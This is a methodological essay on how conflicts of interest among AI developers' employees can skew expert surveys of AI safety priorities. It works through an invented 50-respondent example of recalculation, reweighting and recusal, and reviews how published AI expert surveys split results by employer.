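Inviting employees of rival developers can work when the rivals want opposite things, as they may on the danger of publishing model weights. But if four developers all want to avoid compulsory outside tests, an employee of each may rate the need for such tests at 2 out of 5 instead of an honest 3. Their average rating would then be one point too low, and inviting an employee of a fifth rival would probably not help.

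Medical experience also gives little support to the idea that commercial ties cancel out. In Lurie's study, FDA committee members with ties to a competitor tended to favour the drug under review. A NICE interviewee described an applicant who thought that having funding from many sources meant having no conflict, but the recruiters disagreed.

Balancing works better if organisers look for people with opposite interests instead of different employers. On a question about compulsory testing, they could pair a developer's employee with someone from a firm that sells tests. The two biases may still differ in size, so organisers shouldn't assume the average is correct just because both sides are represented. Equal numbers can also mislead readers. If nine in ten experts hold one view, a panel with five people on each side makes experts look evenly divided.

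### Experts from neighbouring fields

Organisers can also enlarge the pool by inviting people from outside AI safety, many of whom have never worked for an AI company or received money from one. Computer security specialists could judge whether a developer can protect its model weights. Statisticians can assess whether a test has enough trials to support its conclusion, and aircraft and nuclear engineers have long experience of accident reporting.

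Experts from other fields may also know much less about AI. A security specialist might give a 3 to a method for reading a model's internal workings because she has no idea whether it is likely to succeed. A nuclear engineer might assume too confidently that methods for reactors will work for software that its own developers don't fully understand. Such errors can do as much damage as a conflict of interest, and they don't show up on a disclosure form.

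Experts from neighbouring fields also have interests at stake. Security firms sell services to AI developers, and a safety engineer might hope for consulting work if governments required aviation-style inspections. Organisers should give these experts the same disclosure form as everyone else.

Training can narrow the gap in knowledge. One of the two patients on Huo's gallbladder panel has a certificate in guideline panel work and will mentor the other. AI survey organisers could offer a half-day briefing, but if only developers' employees can teach it, the newcomers will depend on them as jurors do. Recruiting teachers from several kinds of organisation would make this less likely.

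Organisers could check beforehand whether outsiders know enough by asking each candidate a few questions about published AI safety results, such as whether a well-known test detected a particular behaviour. They could then assign survey items on a topic only to people who do reasonably well on the questions about it. Developers' employees should take the same quiz, because working at an AI company doesn't make someone an expert on every item.

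## Comparing answers with and without conflicted experts

Survey organisers who can't tell whether leaving out conflicted experts would make a result more accurate can calculate it with and without them and publish both versions. This is possible because the organisers have each person's ratings. A guideline panel that works by consensus produces a single recommendation, and nobody can remove one member's influence from it afterwards.

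### Two research areas and 50 respondents

Suppose 50 people rate two research areas on a five-point scale. Area A is research on making AI models more dependable, which developers could use in their own products. Area B is research on tools for outside auditors, which could lead to requirements that cost developers money. Twenty respondents work for frontier developers, and the other 30 have declared no ties to them. On average, the employees rate A 4.5 and B 3.2, while the others rate A 3.6 and B 4.2.

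A leads by 3.96 to 3.80 in the overall averages, so a funder with money for one area would choose A if the organisers published only those. Reporting the employees' averages separately from everyone else's would let the funder see that A leads only because the employees rate it so much higher than B.

Recalculation means working out the whole ranking again without the conflicted respondents. With only one kind of tie, this reproduces the other respondents' averages, and B leads 4.2 to 3.6. It is more useful when respondents have several kinds of ties, because organisers can remove the employees first, then the shareholders, then the people with grants from developers, and see at which step the order changes.

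Reweighting keeps everybody's answers but changes how much each one counts. Giving each group equal weight stops the group with the most respondents from dominating, but in this example it raises the employees' share of the total weight from 40 to 50 percent, and A's lead grows. The result also depends on how many groups the organisers define. If they split the 30 others into academics, non-profit staff and civil servants, and each of these groups has the same averages as the 30 did together, the employees' share falls to 25 percent and B leads by 3.95 to 3.83.

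Organisers can also weight each group by its share of the field. About 15 percent of technical AI safety researchers work for frontier developers, according to the rough staff count from September 2025. If the 20 employees got 15 percent of the total weight, each would count about a quarter as much as each other respondent, and B would lead by 4.05 to 3.74. But the count is rough enough that developers may really employ a third of the field, in which case A would lead again by a few hundredths of a point. Even with accurate staff figures, the weighted result would only estimate what the whole field thinks, including any bias the field has.

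| Calculation | Area A | Area B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 respondents | 3.96 | 3.80 | A |
| Only the 20 employees | 4.50 | 3.20 | A |
| Only the 30 others | 3.60 | 4.20 | B |
| Two groups with equal weight | 4.05 | 3.70 | A |
| Employees weighted to 15 percent | 3.74 | 4.05 | B |
| Employees recused on B | 3.96 | 4.20 | B |

### Why a rule for votes doesn't protect an average

The employees are a minority of the 50 respondents, so this survey obeys the minority limit, and they still decide which area comes first. The others prefer B by 0.6 points and the employees prefer A by 1.3. The two areas tie when

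employees' share of respondents = 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 1.3) ≈ 32 percent

Above that share, A leads. With 30 other respondents, 14 employees are enough, while a limit of just under one half would allow 29.

If each person had instead voted for one area, and everyone had voted with their group, B would have won 30 to 20. A vote counts the same however strongly the voter feels, but a person has more influence on the averages when her two ratings are further apart. If the employees had given A a 5 and B a 1, five of them would have been enough to outweigh the 30 others. A minority can still change the result of a close vote, but only if some of the others vote the same way.

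Organisers could make a survey more like a vote by asking respondents to choose between areas. This is easy with two areas, but a list of 105 contains 5,460 pairs. Organisers could also rank areas by the median, the middle rating, which doesn't move when someone raises a 4 to a 5 to help a favourite area. But on a five-point scale, so many areas would have a median of 4 that the ranking would barely separate them.

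If the organisers recuse the employees from rating area B, they lose those ratings and learn nothing that they couldn't have calculated afterwards. B scores 4.2 and leads, but 30 people have scored B and 50 have scored A, and the employees raise A's average from 3.6 to 3.96. Had the others given B a 3.9, A would have come first even though the people without ties preferred B. To compare the two areas fairly, the organisers have to use only the people who rated both, which leaves the same 30 respondents as in the recalculation.

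Recusal may still be justified when a respondent might be uncomfortable rating her employer's interests, or when readers wouldn't trust organisers who had collected such ratings. Otherwise it is better to ask every respondent every question and separate the conflicted experts' answers afterwards.

### What AI surveys have published by employer

Published surveys of AI experts often divide respondents into groups, but the groups rarely match the line between frontier developers' employees and everyone else.

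The largest recent example is *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 4,260 responses to a survey of AI researchers carried out in June and July 2024. Of the respondents, 77 percent worked in universities or research organisations and 23 percent in industry or government. The team expected researchers' incentives to differ between sectors and tested whether their worries did too. Researchers in companies were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks, as one would expect if they were protecting their employers. But they were also more likely to name job losses (9 percent against 7) or hype (7 percent against 4) as their single greatest worry, and a company gains little from either answer.

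Forty-seven percent of academic researchers and 43 percent of industry researchers thought AI companies should need explicit permission from creators before training models on their text or images, a rule that would clearly burden developers. Leaving out industry researchers would move the overall figure by about one percentage point at most. This is reassuring about industry researchers in general but less informative about those at frontier developers, because "industry" also includes companies that only use AI, and some of their employees may favor making developers pay for data.

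The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel collects more detail. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe 339 experts in four groups: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. They give the groups equal weight, so before other adjustments an economist counts 1.75 times as much as a policy specialist. They found that differences between the groups were small and rarely statistically significant.

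*Introducing LEAP*, the institute's own summary, reports that 32 of 408 comparisons between pairs of groups showed differences significant at the 5 percent level, which the institute considers similar to what chance would produce. Chance alone would produce about 20. The extra 12 aren't strong evidence of real disagreement, because the same people answered many of the questions and so the comparisons aren't independent. But not finding differences between groups of this size doesn't show that there are none.

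Comparing these groups also does not test for conflicts of interest. Only 20 of the 76 industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, which makes the chips that developers use. Even if all 20 gave higher forecasts than every other industry member, the median of the whole industry group would rise only to about the 68th percentile of the remaining 56, and a reader comparing it with the economists' median might not notice the effect.

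Murphy and colleagues know which respondents work for a leading AI company, because they use this information to weight the answers. Employees of these companies made up 18 percent of the people the team meant to survey but only 8 percent of those who answered the first questionnaire. The team corrected for this by raking, a standard polling method that adjusts the weights until respondents resemble the target group in several ways at once. This raised the employees' share to 16 percent. Raking is a sensible remedy for uneven response rates, but it also roughly doubled the influence of the people with the most direct financial interest, whereas a guideline panel's rules would reduce it.

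The team also checked whether another tie affected the results, as a conflict-of-interest analysis would. It tagged everyone with funding or other links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do the most good and takes a strong interest in AI risk. These people were 28 percent of respondents but 14 percent of the target group. When the team reduced their weight to 14 percent, the overall results barely changed. Murphy and colleagues could publish the same check for laboratory employees, giving those employees' answers zero weight, without collecting new data.

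They also pay panellists partly for the accuracy of their forecasts. This gives an employee a reason to answer honestly, although the payment may be small compared with the value of her shares.

By mid-2026 the panel had been asked about questions that matter a good deal to developers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The summary gives results for experts, the general public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, but doesn't split the experts by employer.

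The superforecasters are still a useful comparison because most of them presumably don't make their living from AI. They gave the same 50 percent for a restricted release. Their median probability that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050 was 70 percent, compared with 62 percent for the experts. If industry ties were making the experts play down the danger, one would expect a gap in this direction. But the gap is small, and most of the panel's experts don't work for developers.

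*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, comes closest to the division that a conflict-of-interest analysis needs. It separates employees at AI companies from four other groups: academic economists, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year. Because the groups share the same median, any weighted combination of them has that median too. Reweighting or excluding groups therefore could not change this result, which protects it from the objection that the organisers picked the wrong mix of people.

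Weights made much more difference in a smaller survey. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and gave separate averages for safety researchers, academics and people in industry. On a five-point scale, they rated their agreement with the statement that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated:

| Group | Average agreement |
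|---|---|
| Safety researchers | 1.57 |
| Academics | 3.27 |
| Industry | 3.57 |
| All respondents | 3.13 |

The overall average is slightly above the neutral value of 3, which indicates agreement. Giving the three named groups equal weight would lower it to 2.80, which indicates disagreement. The overall figure mostly reflects the academics' view because they made up about two thirds of the respondents.

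Field's groups are very small. All nine published averages for safety researchers are whole numbers divided by seven, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. Most of the safety researchers in the sample had taken part in the same fellowship programme, and Field was also affiliated with it. The groups are also based on people's work, not their employers. A safety researcher at a frontier developer could have chosen either "safety researcher" or "industry", the two groups that disagree most.

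Some organisers split the answers by opinion instead. In February 2026, 59 leaders in AI safety and related fields answered a survey before a meeting on existential risk and let the organisers publish their answers. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25 percent. On average, they slightly favoured spending less of the community's resources on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend. The organisers reported that this preference came almost entirely from people who expected highly capable AI after 2032. The published results have no breakdown by employer, even though several questions were about which kinds of work deserve more resources and many respondents may do that work.

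Experts' estimates of AI risk can differ greatly by employer. In a 2021 survey, 44 of about 117 people working on long-term AI risk estimated the chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. Of the 27 who named their organisation, the five from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for its pessimism about AI, gave an average of 80 percent. The other 22 averaged about 28 percent.

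The average for all 27 respondents was about 37 percent. It would be 28 percent without MIRI and 54 percent if MIRI and everyone else were each given half the weight. MIRI's staff had no shares to protect, so a survey that recorded only financial ties to developers would have missed the largest known difference between its respondents. The person who ran the survey also worked at MIRI and acknowledged that this might have affected the answers. OpenAI employees also took part, but these averages count them among the 22 respondents from outside MIRI. The figures are old and come from a handful of people, so they are weak evidence of what either group thinks now.

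O'Brien and colleagues listed the research areas on which respondents to their 2025 priorities survey disagreed most, but readers can't tell whether the disagreement was between company employees and academics. Splitting the ratings for a single area by employer would probably have been useless, because each area had about five raters and roughly a quarter of respondents worked in industry research, so a typical area had one industry rating.

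### What a gap between groups can't show

Chance alone can produce large gaps between groups this small. Suppose individual ratings have a standard deviation of one point. In the invented survey, the gap of 0.9 points on area A then has a standard error of about 0.29, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If only two employees and three others had rated A, the standard error would be 0.91, and the same gap would be very weak evidence of a real difference. Even with 50 respondents, A's overall lead of 0.16 could easily be due to chance, so the organisers should hesitate to call either area the winner before they consider conflicts.

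They can learn more from small groups by combining items. If they have predicted which areas would benefit developers and which would cost developers money, they can compare the groups across all the areas of each kind. This also helps to distinguish bias from a habit of giving high marks. Employees who simply rated generously would give both areas higher marks than the others did, but in the example they rate A 0.9 points higher and B 1.0 points lower.

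Recalculation can also expose individual respondents. Suppose only one employee had joined the 30 others, and the organisers published an average for A of 3.65 with her and 3.60 without her. Readers could work out that she had given it a 5. The risk is greater when organisers publish each person's answers. The 2021 survey's chart showed the individual estimates of all but one respondent, with colours for organisations and shapes for types of work, so colleagues might have recognised one another even without names. Organisers can avoid this by setting a minimum group size, perhaps ten, and having someone independent check smaller groups and report only whether the order changed.

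Undeclared ties make the groups look more alike than they are. Suppose six of the 30 others secretly own shares in a developer and rate the areas as the employees do. The 24 people with no ties would then average about 3.4 for A and 4.5 for B. They would rate B almost 1.1 points higher than A, but the organisers would publish a gap of only 0.6. A small difference between the groups is therefore only weak evidence that interests don't matter, especially if many people chose not to answer the questions about ties.

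Even a large, reliable gap wouldn't show which group is right, because conflicts of interest, inside information and earlier opinions can all produce one. If the organisers present the ranking without employees as the corrected one, they assume that conflicts of interest caused the gap. They should publish both rankings, tell readers that the order depends on whose answers are included, and give each group's reasons.

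Forecasts are easier to check than priorities, because no event will reveal the correct rating of a research area. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to compare the accuracy of its expert groups as its questions resolve. If laboratory employees forecast better, that would be a good reason to keep their answers. But being right about next year's test scores doesn't make someone impartial about whether her employer should pay for audits.

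### What to decide before seeing the ratings

Three of the six calculations in the first table put A first and three put B first, and organisers could give a reasonable defence of most of them. The plan they publish before the survey opens should therefore cover more than the scoring formula. It should settle:

- which ranking is the main one, and which others they will publish beside it
- which ties put someone in the conflicted group, including what happens to former employees and to people who chose "prefer not to say"
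- how many groups there are, what weight each has, and where any figures for the whole field come from
- which answer to each item would benefit people with each kind of tie
- how small a group can be before they stop reporting it separately
- how large a change in score or rank they will treat as important.

The last decision matters most when the list of areas is long. If organisers test 105 areas for a gap between employees and others at the 5 percent level, they should expect about five significant gaps even if the two groups think alike. Someone looking for evidence of industry bias could publicise those five.

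An analysis plan shouldn't stop organisers from exploring the data. If they notice that people who recently left a developer rate audits higher than anyone else, that would be worth reporting, as long as they say the comparison wasn't planned.
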